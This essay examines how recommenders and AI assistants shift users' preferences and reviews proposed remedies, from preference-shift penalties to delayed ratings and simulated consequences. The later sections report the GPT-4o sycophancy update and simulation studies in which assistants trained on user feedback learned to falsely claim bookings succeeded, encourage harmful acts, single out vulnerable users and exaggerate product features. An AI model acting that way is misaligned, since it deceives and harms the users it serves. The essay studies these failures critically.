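Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that before releasing a new recommender, a company estimate how it would change people. They acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted change recommenders cause in practice.

Their method starts with records of what past recommenders offered each user and what the user picked. A neural network learns to infer the user's preferences at each moment from this history. The records don't contain preferences, so the researchers assume that the more a user values an item, the more likely they are to pick it. The network's estimates are judged by how well they predict, under this assumption, what the user picked next.

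The company can then simulate the new recommender. The recommender offers a list, the model picks an item as the user might, and the network updates its estimate of the user's preferences. The company repeats this many times to forecast how those preferences would change.

To judge the forecast, the researchers compare it with "safe" shifts, meaning changes they have some reason to trust. The distance between the two is:

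D = the expected sum over all steps t of [value of xₜ given uₜ − value of xₜ given sₜ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t under the new recommender, uₜ is the user's preferences at that step, and sₜ is the preferences they would have had on the safe path. In the example, ten days of commentary are worth 62 points by the preferences the man has under the feed's influence and 20 by his original preferences, so D is 42.

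The researchers use two safe paths, one in which the user's initial preferences never change and one in which they develop as they would under random recommendations. Subtracting a multiple of the distance from each path from the score has the same effect as rewarding items that the user would also have valued on that path. The training objective therefore adds up an item's value under the user's current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The weights are a choice, like λ in other cost terms, and the researchers made all three equal.

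Suppose the man would value commentary at 3 from the fourth day on if his feed were random. Ten days of commentary then score 62 + 20 + 27 = 109. If his liking for woodworking never changes, ten days of woodworking score 50 + 50 + 50 = 150, so the system shows him woodworking and does not change his tastes.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose choices were more predictable at two points in the range of possible tastes, which gave a recommender a reason to move people there. These are the average totals when the system could learn directly from the simulated users:

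| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty drove almost everyone to the same tastes. Its users were the most satisfied when judged by their current preferences, but their original selves would have disliked what they were watching. The short-horizon recommender moved people in the same direction, though less far. With the penalty, the long-horizon system kept people much closer to both safe paths, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though few companies would willingly accept it.

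A real company would have to rely on the learned model instead of users' true preferences. When the researchers evaluated the systems this way, the penalised system still scored higher than the unpenalised one, but the unpenalised one looked less harmful than it was. Measured by users' initial preferences, the unpenalised system's estimated value was 1.28, but its true value was −0.08.

All of these tests used simulated users, because researchers can't check an estimate against a real person's true preferences. The researchers also deliberately designed the simulation so that a system could score better by changing users' preferences. Their results show that the method can work if real people's preferences change roughly as the simulation assumes, but nobody knows whether they do.

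### What each baseline wrongly forbids

The example could use jazz instead of political commentary. The man values jazz at 2, and after three days of listening he values it at 8. Every number stays the same, so the penalised system does not introduce him to jazz, for the same reason that it did not make him angry. Most people would welcome one change and object to the other, but the formula has no information that distinguishes them.

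Initial preferences are the stricter baseline, since any new enthusiasm for what the feed shows counts as a possible harm. This baseline also gives great weight to what a person wanted when measurement began. Someone who joins a platform the week after a divorce may spend that week watching sad films, and a system tied to those preferences would treat her recovery as a deviation. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude and don't want a system that tries to keep people as they are.

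The random feed allows for some change in a person's tastes, but it is a stand-in for the researchers' ideal, which is how those tastes would develop if the person knew about all the available content and had full control over what they came to like. Nobody can observe that, so the researchers used random recommendations, which at least remove the recommender's own selection. But if someone can learn to love difficult music only by hearing easier pieces first, a random feed would rarely lead them to love it, and the penalty would count against a recommender that did.

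A random feed can also be too permissive. If two-thirds of a platform's videos are angry commentary, two-thirds of its random recommendations will be too, and a drift towards anger will count as natural. Even in the simulation, users' tastes drifted towards one end of the range under the random feed and towards the opposite end under the other recommenders.

These faults matter less if a company uses the distance as a warning. The researchers suggest that a large distance should prompt someone to investigate, and a person who looked at the two cases could tell jazz from outrage. If the distance is part of the objective, the system avoids both before anyone looks.

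### Removing the reason to change people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to avoid deciding which changes to a user's preferences are good. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, and its main example is a user's preferences. The system is still rewarded for a high score, but not for any part of the score that comes from its effect on something delicate.

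They illustrate this with a system whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. With an ordinary objective, the system pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. With a path-specific objective, it evaluates each plan as if the person would stay where they are. Pushing gains nothing because the short way still counts as blocked in that calculation, so the system goes the long way round. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

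For the man with the woodworking videos, the system would plan as if he will always value commentary at 2, so ten days of it would score 20 instead of 62. If a friend gets him interested in politics and his rating of commentary rises to 8, the system can start recommending it. This is an advantage over a penalty based on initial preferences, which would count his new interest against the system forever.

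Farquhar and colleagues tested the path-specific objective on a simulated platform with ten types of user and ten types of article, where people became more interested in whatever they saw. The objective slowed the drift in preferences but didn't stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender causes more, even without an incentive to change preferences, because it keeps showing people the same topics.

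Removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences is enough only if those preferences are stable, which the researchers define as unlikely to change for the worse as a side effect. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences from many directions, but they accept that stability is hard to prove. If preferences are not stable, small accidental shifts can accumulate. A system that bases each decision on the person's current preferences will treat yesterday's accidental shift as today's starting point.

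The calculation also needs a model of what people's preferences would have been without the system's influence. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't supply such a model for effects over more than one step. A company would have to make further assumptions or rely on a simulation, as with the penalty method.

### Eight objectives and how each one fails

Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask whether any objective can handle preferences that a system is able to influence. In one of their examples, Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant must either break her earlier rule or override her current request. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could instead soothe her worries about her health until she no longer minds. She would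 end up truly satisfied, but the outcome would have horrified her when she made the rule.

The paper compares eight objectives:

| What the system maximises | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the preferences held at that moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction judged by final preferences | Earlier objections don't count, so any influence that wins approval in the end is allowed |
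| Satisfaction judged by initial preferences | People can become locked into old preferences, or suffer for the sake of them |
| Satisfaction judged by the preferences people would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on that path, and harmful influence is still possible |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with no departure from that path allowed | The system can often do little or nothing |
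| Satisfaction at the next moment only | Clickbait and similar influence remain, and the system is less capable |
| Satisfaction judged by preferences the designers consider correct | Someone has to decide which preferences are correct |
| An outcome at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Inaction may be the only option that qualifies |

Another example shows how the first and last objectives fail in opposite ways. A system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Each showing is worth −100 points by his original preferences, but +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. Under the first objective, the second showing cancels the initial loss and the third produces a net gain, so the system converts him. Under the last objective, called ParetoUD, the system must not show him any, because even one would leave his original self worse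 off than if the system had done nothing.

A system that serves people's initial preferences can still have reason to change them. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. The system would push him into poetry and keep him there, although by then he would want to stop. The same objective can also prevent welcome changes. A therapy chatbot trained on what a client approved of at the start might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question.

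ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight, but it allows some influence. If an assistant found Alice a healthy dish that she enjoyed as much as a burger, both the Alice who made the rule and the hungry Alice might prefer that to no help. The method fails when her selves disagree about everything the assistant could do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that in such cases people should ask whether to build the system at all.

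The researchers assumed complete knowledge of people's preferences and how they change, so better data would not remove the dilemma. Their deliberately tiny examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would fail on a real platform. The researchers are cautiously optimistic because people usually do an acceptable job of helping friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes should count.

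### Limits on change

A more recent proposal accepts that systems will change people and tries to limit how much. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, compare a person's expected preferences under the system with their expected preferences under a baseline. They call for two limits:

sum of the gaps over all time steps ≤ B

gap at any one time step ≤ δ

B is a budget for total influence, and δ is meant to limit how fast preferences move. But as written, the second formula limits the size of the gap, not how fast it grows, so preferences could move to the limit in a single step. The budget counts the gap at every step, so if B is 20 and the steps are weeks, a gap of 2 points uses up the budget in ten weeks. A lasting love of jazz would eventually exceed any fixed budget, while a short period of intense anger might not.

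Kanwal and Tran do not fix a single baseline because they think it should depend on the setting. For a tutoring system, they suggest a comparison with a human tutor, which would allow a great deal of change. They also recognise that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone who is already becoming more addicted, so they add other conditions, including that the person should endorse the outcome when looking back. On its own, that condition is weak because it relies on the person's final preferences, and successful manipulation also makes people approve of the result. The proposal has not been tested experimentally.

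Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, think the problem is representing people by their preferences at all. A ranking of options can't show whether someone put work before family out of ambition or because of social pressure. They want systems to record what people value and why, so that the systems can distinguish a change of mind someone would endorse after reflection from one caused by manipulation. If the system in the jazz example knew that the man values music as something to share with his daughter, it would have a reason to recommend jazz that doesn't apply to outrage. But they describe such methods as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

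*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the analysis from one user to a whole population and points out that values also change between generations and after sudden events. A baseline that was reasonable when a company measured it may be out of date a few years later.

Users can also protect themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models opinions on a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). A user who always clicks ends up with this opinion:

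η × first opinion + (1 − η) × position of the recommended articles

Suppose η, the weight of the first opinion, is 0.4. Someone who starts at −1 and keeps seeing articles at +1 ends up at −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, mildly in favour of what they used to oppose. If they click less and less over time, their opinion returns to −1. Users can instead adjust their clicking to how far they have moved, which keeps the drift within a limit they set while still letting them read a moderate amount. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) finds conditions under which such users are better off in both the short and the long run, despite reading less. But users can only protect themselves this way if they notice their opinion moving, and a new opinion may simply feel like a better one.

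### When is a cost term paternalistic?

A company that ranks something lower for users' own good, even though they choose to watch it, can be accused of paternalism. This objection doesn't apply to every cost term. When the company lowers a post because it is likely to cause trouble for someone else, it is protecting that other person, and when it lowers videos that a user has said they regret watching, it is applying the user's own standard. The hard case is a user who scrolls for three hours a night, says they are happy with that, and gets a duller feed because the company thinks they should be doing something else.

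One reason to defer to such people is that the company knows little about their circumstances. It may see that someone scrolled for three hours, but not that an ill parent who couldn't be left alone was asleep in the next room. The company could also serve its own interests by defining well-being in whatever way costs it least. And if it is wrong, it makes the same mistake with millions of people at once.

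People also disagree about what well-being is. *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (Docherty and Biega, 2022) describes three broad accounts of it. Hedonistic accounts concern how good people feel, eudaimonic accounts concern whether they live well and fulfil their capacities, and structural accounts concern the conditions of their lives, such as income, housing and pollution. The paper cites a review that found 45 versions of the eudaimonic account alone, with 63 different measures.

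Each account would lead to a different cost term. For example, a cleaner might watch comedies for an hour when she gets home from a night shift. A survey of her mood would show no cost. A measure of personal growth might count the hour as a cost of the feed, because she had hoped to study for a qualification. Under a structural account, the relevant factors would be her working hours and pay, which no ranking can change.

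Judgments about which preferences are good for a person also vary by culture. A young man who spends every evening answering messages from his parents and cousins may seem to lack independence by one culture's standards and to be a good son by another's. If a company used a questionnaire about autonomy to set its cost term, his evenings might count as a loss of agency. Docherty and Biega also warn that people have used claims about what is natural for human beings to justify colonial rule and to deny women the vote, so they ask who defines a good life and whose interests the definition serves.

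But deferring to users isn't a neutral policy, because a feed has to put something first, and whatever it puts first will influence people. Ranking by engagement favors impulsive preferences over reflective ones. "Let users decide" doesn't help Alice's assistant, because Alice has made conflicting decisions. Docherty and Biega themselves object to making users individually responsible for their digital well-being, because they think it lets platforms avoid accountability.

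Societies also accept some deliberate shaping of preferences. Kanwal and Tran mention schools that teach fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns against smoking. Medical ethics distinguishes free choices from those made under coercion or because of illness. A designer could argue on similar grounds for a cost term against compulsive use. The comparison is limited because people can usually see a health campaign and argue against it, but they get no sign that a post has dropped from third place to three-hundredth. Publishing the cost term and letting users switch it off would answer part of that objection.

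### Letting users choose the objective

If users choose the objective themselves, the company doesn't need a theory of the good life. The cleaner could ask for comedies after a shift and, on days off, a reminder about her course. The young man could tell the feed that family comes first.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that ranks a feed by values drawn from a standard list in psychology. The researchers found that the method worked well with one value at a time, then designed a preregistered experiment in which people chose several. They wanted to test whether people could recognise a feed built to their own specification, and whether that became harder as they adjusted more values. Having more settings lets people describe what they want more precisely, but makes it harder for them to judge whether they got it. Someone who asks for more kindness,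 more ambition and less tradition may not be able to tell whether a feed is the right compromise.

A bigger obstacle is that most people never open the settings. Participants in the Partnership on AI's workshop heard that only one or two percent of users adjust a control. If that's right, nearly everyone would have whatever objective the company chose. The few who change their settings are probably unusual, so the company can't assume that everyone else wants the same.

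Evidence from Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment is more encouraging. Surveys helped the people who received time limits to choose their settings, and most of them kept using the limits. People may be willing to choose if someone asks them directly and makes it easy, even if they would never look for a settings menu on their own.

A company could therefore ask every new user this question, and repeat it from time to time because people change. For those who don't answer, it could base the default on what a random sample of users choose after some thought. This default would still be a choice made on other people's behalf, and it would suit users with unusual wishes badly. But it has a better claim to represent users than a default based on clicks or the designer's opinions.

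An assistant could handle Alice's two requests with an overnight delay like the one on changing those limits. She could cancel a standing rule at any time, but the cancellation would take effect the next day. She would keep the final say, and a craving would override the rule only if it lasted overnight. Alice should decide in advance whether she wants the delay, since some people would find it insulting.

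Asking users what they want doesn't fully avoid the problem of influence, whenever they are asked. A user who sets an objective after five years on a platform has tastes the platform helped to form. Asking early reduces this problem, and asking again later lets people correct mistakes they made when they were new.

### The privacy price

A feed that ranks by clicks needs data on what people clicked. To account for the harm of a late night, it would also need data on when they slept, and to detect a preference shift it would need a running estimate of what they want and how that is changing. Such records can be very sensitive. Docherty and Biega cite research that used browsing histories to detect eating disorders and social media data to detect depression and suicidal thoughts. They also cite a warning that behavioural data doesn't simply reflect people's inner traits, so a company's damaging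 record about someone could also be wrong.

The model in the 2022 simulations could also be misused. It predicts how a person's preferences would change under any feed, so a company could use it to find the feed that changes them least or the one that shifts them most towards a sponsor's product. Carroll and colleagues argue that their later theoretical work adds little to this risk, because companies can already influence people by rewarding a system for the outcome they want, and avoiding unwanted influence is harder. That defence is fair for a theory but less reassuring for a detailed model of millions of particular people, which someone could steal, sell or demand in court.

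How much a company needs to know about its users depends on how it uses the information. It could test whether a new ranking shifts people's tastes by following a few thousand volunteers, reporting only averages and then deleting the data. A cost term that responds to each user's state needs current information about every user, although some of it could stay on the user's phone. A user who sets the feed to stop at eleven reveals much less than one whose tiredness the company has to infer.

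## How could an assistant be trained to count these costs?

A feed has to infer that someone is tired, but people often tell an assistant directly. They describe their bad days, quarrels and plans because they want help with them. How the assistant responds depends largely on who rated its answers during training and when they rated them.

### What an immediate rating rewards

Suppose a nurse comes home from a terrible shift at eleven at night and asks an assistant to write her resignation letter. It could give either of two answers:

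- The first agrees that her manager has treated her badly, tells her she deserves better and supplies a finished letter.
- The second sympathises, asks whether she wants to leave the job or only the night shifts, and offers to draft a request for different hours that she can think about in the morning.

If people rate the answers immediately, most will probably prefer the first. It relieves the nurse's distress, agrees with her and finishes the task, while the second leaves her with a question to answer at the end of a bad day. These are often good reasons to prefer an answer, and a nurse who decided months ago to leave should simply get her letter. But an immediate rating can't show whether this nurse will be glad she sent it.

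Training can then turn a majority preference into a near-universal habit. Suppose 80 percent of raters pick the first answer. To reproduce that figure, the reward model has to score it ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points, above the second. Engineers then train the assistant to earn more reward, usually with the kind of penalty, weighted by β, that keeps a recommender close to its reference model. If the assistant originally gave the first answer 30 percent of the time, training has this effect:

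| β | How often the assistant gives the first answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.25 | 99% |

One rater in five preferred the second answer, but when the penalty is weak the trained assistant almost never gives it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI saw a version of this problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

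OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

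Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 6 points and a flattering one 4, while signals based on user approval give them 5 and 9:

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| 40% | 5.6 | 6.0 |

If two changes each move 20 percent of the weight to user approval, the honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one when engineers test either change alone, but lower when they combine the two. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't give the actual weights.

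OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The results of its automated behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

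That user trial was poorly suited to detecting the problem. It measured success by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had just added the thumbs ratings to the training reward, so a model that had become better at getting thumbs up would do well in the trial.

Most of the remedies in OpenAI's longer account concern testing. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. In its first post about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its core training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog entry also titled *Sycophancy in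 GPT-4o*, quotes the company's admission in that post that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A test for sycophancy covers only part of what makes advice good. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies in which experts compared advice from language models with the most popular advice on Reddit. GPT-4o did better than its successor GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The experts judged only the advice itself, so their ratings can't show which model's advice would have left people better off a month later.

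### An earlier warning from simulations

Five months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that they had trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the assistant learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk them out of the trip. In another, it learned to agree with political opinions, however extreme. In a third, which resembled therapy, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the assistant learned to encourage them.

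Not every real user would reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2 percent of them approved of harmful answers, the assistant learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. A company that looked at average behaviour would have seen very little wrong. Standard tests often showed no substantial increase in sycophancy or toxicity either.

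Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the data worked somewhat better, but the assistant sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

The experiment made vulnerable users easier to identify than they would be in real life, because the researchers gave them background descriptions implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in general, but argue that a small minority who respond this way is enough to cause the problem.

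Evidence from real people has since supported part of their case. Cheng and colleagues' experiments and Anthropic's study of Claude both found that people can approve of answers that may harm them. The GPT-4o update showed that a flattering model can pass a large company's checks. None of this evidence shows a commercial assistant singling out vulnerable users as the simulated one did.

### What happens over days and weeks

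A cost term for assistants requires evidence of how conversations affect people afterwards. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people to represent the UK population. Each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. About 95 percent answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

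By then, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group. They were hardly more careful when more was at stake, since over 60 percent followed even the advice with the most serious consequences. When the assistant had personal information about people, 77.7 percent followed its advice, compared with 73.6 percent when it didn't.

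Getting advice on a problem improved well-being no more than talking about hobbies. On an index combining several questionnaires, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, who had discussed hobbies, immediately afterwards. At the second survey they scored 0.02 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Roughly 6 to 8 percent of people developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, whichever kind of conversation they had.

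The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. The researchers also built a filter that replaced potentially harmful answers before anyone saw them. Only about 1 percent of participants would have needed it, but it makes the trial a poor guide to assistants without one.

In a longer study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

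The differences between these versions were small. Compared with people who used text for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice ended 0.03 points less lonely, on a four-point scale, and 0.11 points less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, on a five-point scale. People given personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own, but 0.06 points less dependent.

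Comparing people at equal amounts of use may make the voices look better than they were. The engaging voice led people to use the chatbot more, for an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Heavier users were lonelier at the end, socialised less, depended more on the chatbot and reported more compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But people chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, so loneliness may have led to heavier use as well as the other way round.

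Across the whole sample, both loneliness and socialising fell slightly. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they can't rule out other explanations, such as holidays or the season.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether an assistant affects people more when it has information about them. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. In one group, the assistant received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. In another, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and in a third, it started afresh each day.

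Repeated use, rather than personalisation, accounted for most of the changes in how close people felt to the assistant and how competent and useful they found it. Personalisation did affect how people felt about seeking advice and sharing information. A test of a single conversation would therefore have missed some of the changes, with or without personalisation.

### The case that training is short-sighted

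In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton and colleagues at Google argue that training on immediate approval captures an assistant's benefits far better than its costs. A user feels the relief of a finished task straight away and can reward it. Many costs build up over repeated use, by which time nobody connects them with a particular answer. The paper divides well-being into four facets and finds the same pattern in each:

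| Facet | Benefits that a rating can capture | Costs that it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity | Less mental effort, faster work | Weaker memory, critical thinking and expertise |
| Social health | Companionship, practice for difficult conversations | Less patience with other people, withdrawal |
| Emotional well-being | Comfort at any hour | Dependence on the assistant, less resilience |
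| Identity and agency | Confidence, freedom to explore who one is | Less trust in one's own judgement |

Some of the costs in the paper are externalities, which even a much later rating would miss. For example, people who develop their ideas with similar assistants may end up with more similar ideas, even if each person is pleased with their own. People who get answers on demand may also learn less and so add less to shared knowledge. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that this last point is speculative.

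The paper attributes these harms only partly to training. It proposes that developers pursue short-term and long-term benefits together and work out when the two conflict, but it offers no formula for doing so. It leaves open how to measure the long-term effects at scale, how to trace them to an assistant's behaviour, how far ahead to look, whose welfare should count, and when such an objective would become paternalistic.

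These gaps matter because the four facets can conflict. A widower who talks to an assistant every night may feel calmer and sleep better, but stop phoning his brother. The same behaviour can also affect people differently. The paper cites research in which companion chatbots improved the well-being of people who already had moderate social networks, and other research in which users became dependent on them. A fixed penalty for emotional support would protect some users but deprive others of support that helps them.

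### Asking for the rating later

The simplest remedy is to ask people to rate an answer once they have lived with its consequences. Suppose many nurses make the same request, and the assistant gives each of them one of the two answers at random. These are their average ratings out of 10:

| | Rated immediately | Rated two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Finished resignation letter | 9 | 3 |
| Question and offer to draft a request | 6 | 8 |

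Training on the immediate ratings favours the letter, and training on the later ones favours the question. If the later rating has weight w and the immediate one has weight 1 − w, the letter scores 9 − 6w and the question scores 6 + 2w, so the question scores higher when w is above 0.375. A developer who gave the later rating a weight of 0.25 would be counting the regret, but the training would still favour the letter.

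The random assignment is necessary because no nurse experiences the results of both answers.

Luettgau and colleagues' trial suggests that the wording of a follow-up question matters too. A developer would learn almost nothing about a single answer by asking users about their general well-being, because even a whole conversation about a problem had no detectable effect on well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. The researchers also asked whether the advice had made people feel better. Those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and the gap was the same for advice about hobbies.

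An assistant trained on that question could therefore score well by giving advice that people are likely to follow, such as "go for a walk". Training could also still reward flattery. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow the assistant's advice when it flattered them more. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a delay wouldn't by itself remove the incentive to flatter.

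### Simulating the consequences

Waiting two weeks for each rating is slow, and people have to receive bad advice before anyone learns that it was bad. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the consequences instead, and test the method on assistants that advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses.

In the shopping version, the assistant can see a table with the prices and features of three products, but the customer can't. Training has four steps:

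1. A language model plays a customer, who talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy something.
2. The simulation reveals what happened, for instance that the new television lacks a feature the customer wanted.
3. The simulated customer compares two such experiences and picks the better one.
4. The researchers train the assistant on these picks.

They also calculate how well the customer really did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the customer's requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $2,000 and the customer buys a suitable one for $2,500, the score is 0.8.

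In one case, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three had it. An assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed two did. A customer who believed it and bought one of those two would score −1. The assistant trained with simulated consequences said none was suitable, so its customer could buy nothing and score 0.

Across the shopping tests, training with immediate ratings again raised customers' satisfaction while their true score fell below zero. Training with simulated consequences raised both, and the true score ended above zero. Liang and colleagues also report that real people made better choices and were more satisfied with the assistant trained on simulated consequences. Although it was trained only on shopping, that assistant also did better on general tests of truthfulness.

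The method works because the simulation bases the outcome on facts about the product, which the assistant can't change by what it says. If the assistant exaggerates a television's resolution, the customer may be persuaded to buy it, but the simulated outcome still depends on the actual resolution. The researchers argue that even an inaccurate simulation gives the assistant no reason to distort the customer's expectations, as long as the simulation's errors don't depend on what the assistant said.

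That is much harder to do for the nurse. A shop has a table of product features, but no such table shows whether she will miss her colleagues or find another job. A language model would have to predict these outcomes without such data, and if it tends to predict that bold decisions turn out well, the assistant will learn to recommend them. Some of the consequences are also psychological. If the assistant has convinced her that her manager is a bully, that belief will affect how she judges the outcome, so a realistic simulation would have to account for what the assistant said. The method therefore works better for costs that someone can check against facts than for loneliness or lost self-trust.

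### Scoring a whole conversation

Another option is to reward the assistant for how a conversation turns out as well as for its separate answers. Suppose a student needs help with three fraction problems. Full solutions are rated 8, 8 and 8, for a total of 24, while hints are rated 5, 6 and 7, for a total of 18. The developer then adds 10 points if the student can solve a fourth problem alone. If only the student who received hints can do it, the total for hints rises to 28, above the 24 for solutions. The assistant can then learn to accept lower ratings early in a conversation for a better result at the end.

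However, rewarding an assistant for later results helps only if those results are good for the user. In another of Williams and colleagues' simulations, users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Later in the conversation, they reported what they had done and rated the assistant's replies. The simulation gave users who went ahead a pleasant experience, which could raise their later ratings. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks of smoking so that more users would try it. Its reward covered more than one reply, but the conversation ended long before any harm to the user's health.

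The researchers acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic, but it still shows that optimizing over a longer period can make manipulation more rewarding, because the assistant gains by influencing what users do between ratings. A developer could also choose a poor measure of the whole conversation, such as its length or whether the user comes back. Denton and colleagues warn that recommender companies did much the same when they replaced clicks with "long-term value" but measured it mostly by retention.

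### Writing users' interests into the rules

Developers can also write down what they want and have a language model apply it. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model compares two answers against written principles and picks the better one. Engineers use these picks to train the reward model, in place of some human choices. One principle might be to prefer the answer that the user would be more likely to endorse a month later. Others could draw on Gabriel and colleagues, who argue that relationships with assistants should preserve people's autonomy and not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement.

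This method needs no follow-up survey, and it can use what the user has said. If the nurse mentions that she has wanted to leave since the spring, the judging model can favour the letter. But the model is still predicting what will be good for her, often from a few sentences. Denton and colleagues add that such methods generally judge answers in isolation, so they would miss a habit that forms over many answers that are each reasonable.

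A rule also has no effect unless training or testing gives it enough weight. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update.

A sensible-sounding rule can be wrong. Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot might become more emotionally distant as someone uses it more, and encourage them to see other people. Their own results give some reason for caution. Among heavy users, those with the neutral voice socialised less and reported more compulsive use than those who used text, even though the neutral voice was less supportive. Encouraging people to see friends might still help, but the trial didn't test either part of the rule.

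### Tests before release and terms in training

A developer can measure a cost without training an assistant to reduce it. Suppose a company has three versions of an assistant and refuses to release any that gives sycophantic answers more than 10 percent of the time. The last column shows what would happen if it instead subtracted one point of approval for each percentage point of sycophancy:

| Version | User approval | Sycophantic answers | Approval minus penalty |
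|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 4% | 56 |
| B | 64 | 9% | 55 |
| C | 70 | 15% | 55 |

With the release test alone, the company chooses B, the most popular version that passes. The test only sets a cap, so B's 9 percent doesn't count against it. With the penalty, the company chooses A. If the company put the penalty into training, every update to the model would also push against sycophancy, even in versions that would have passed the test without it.

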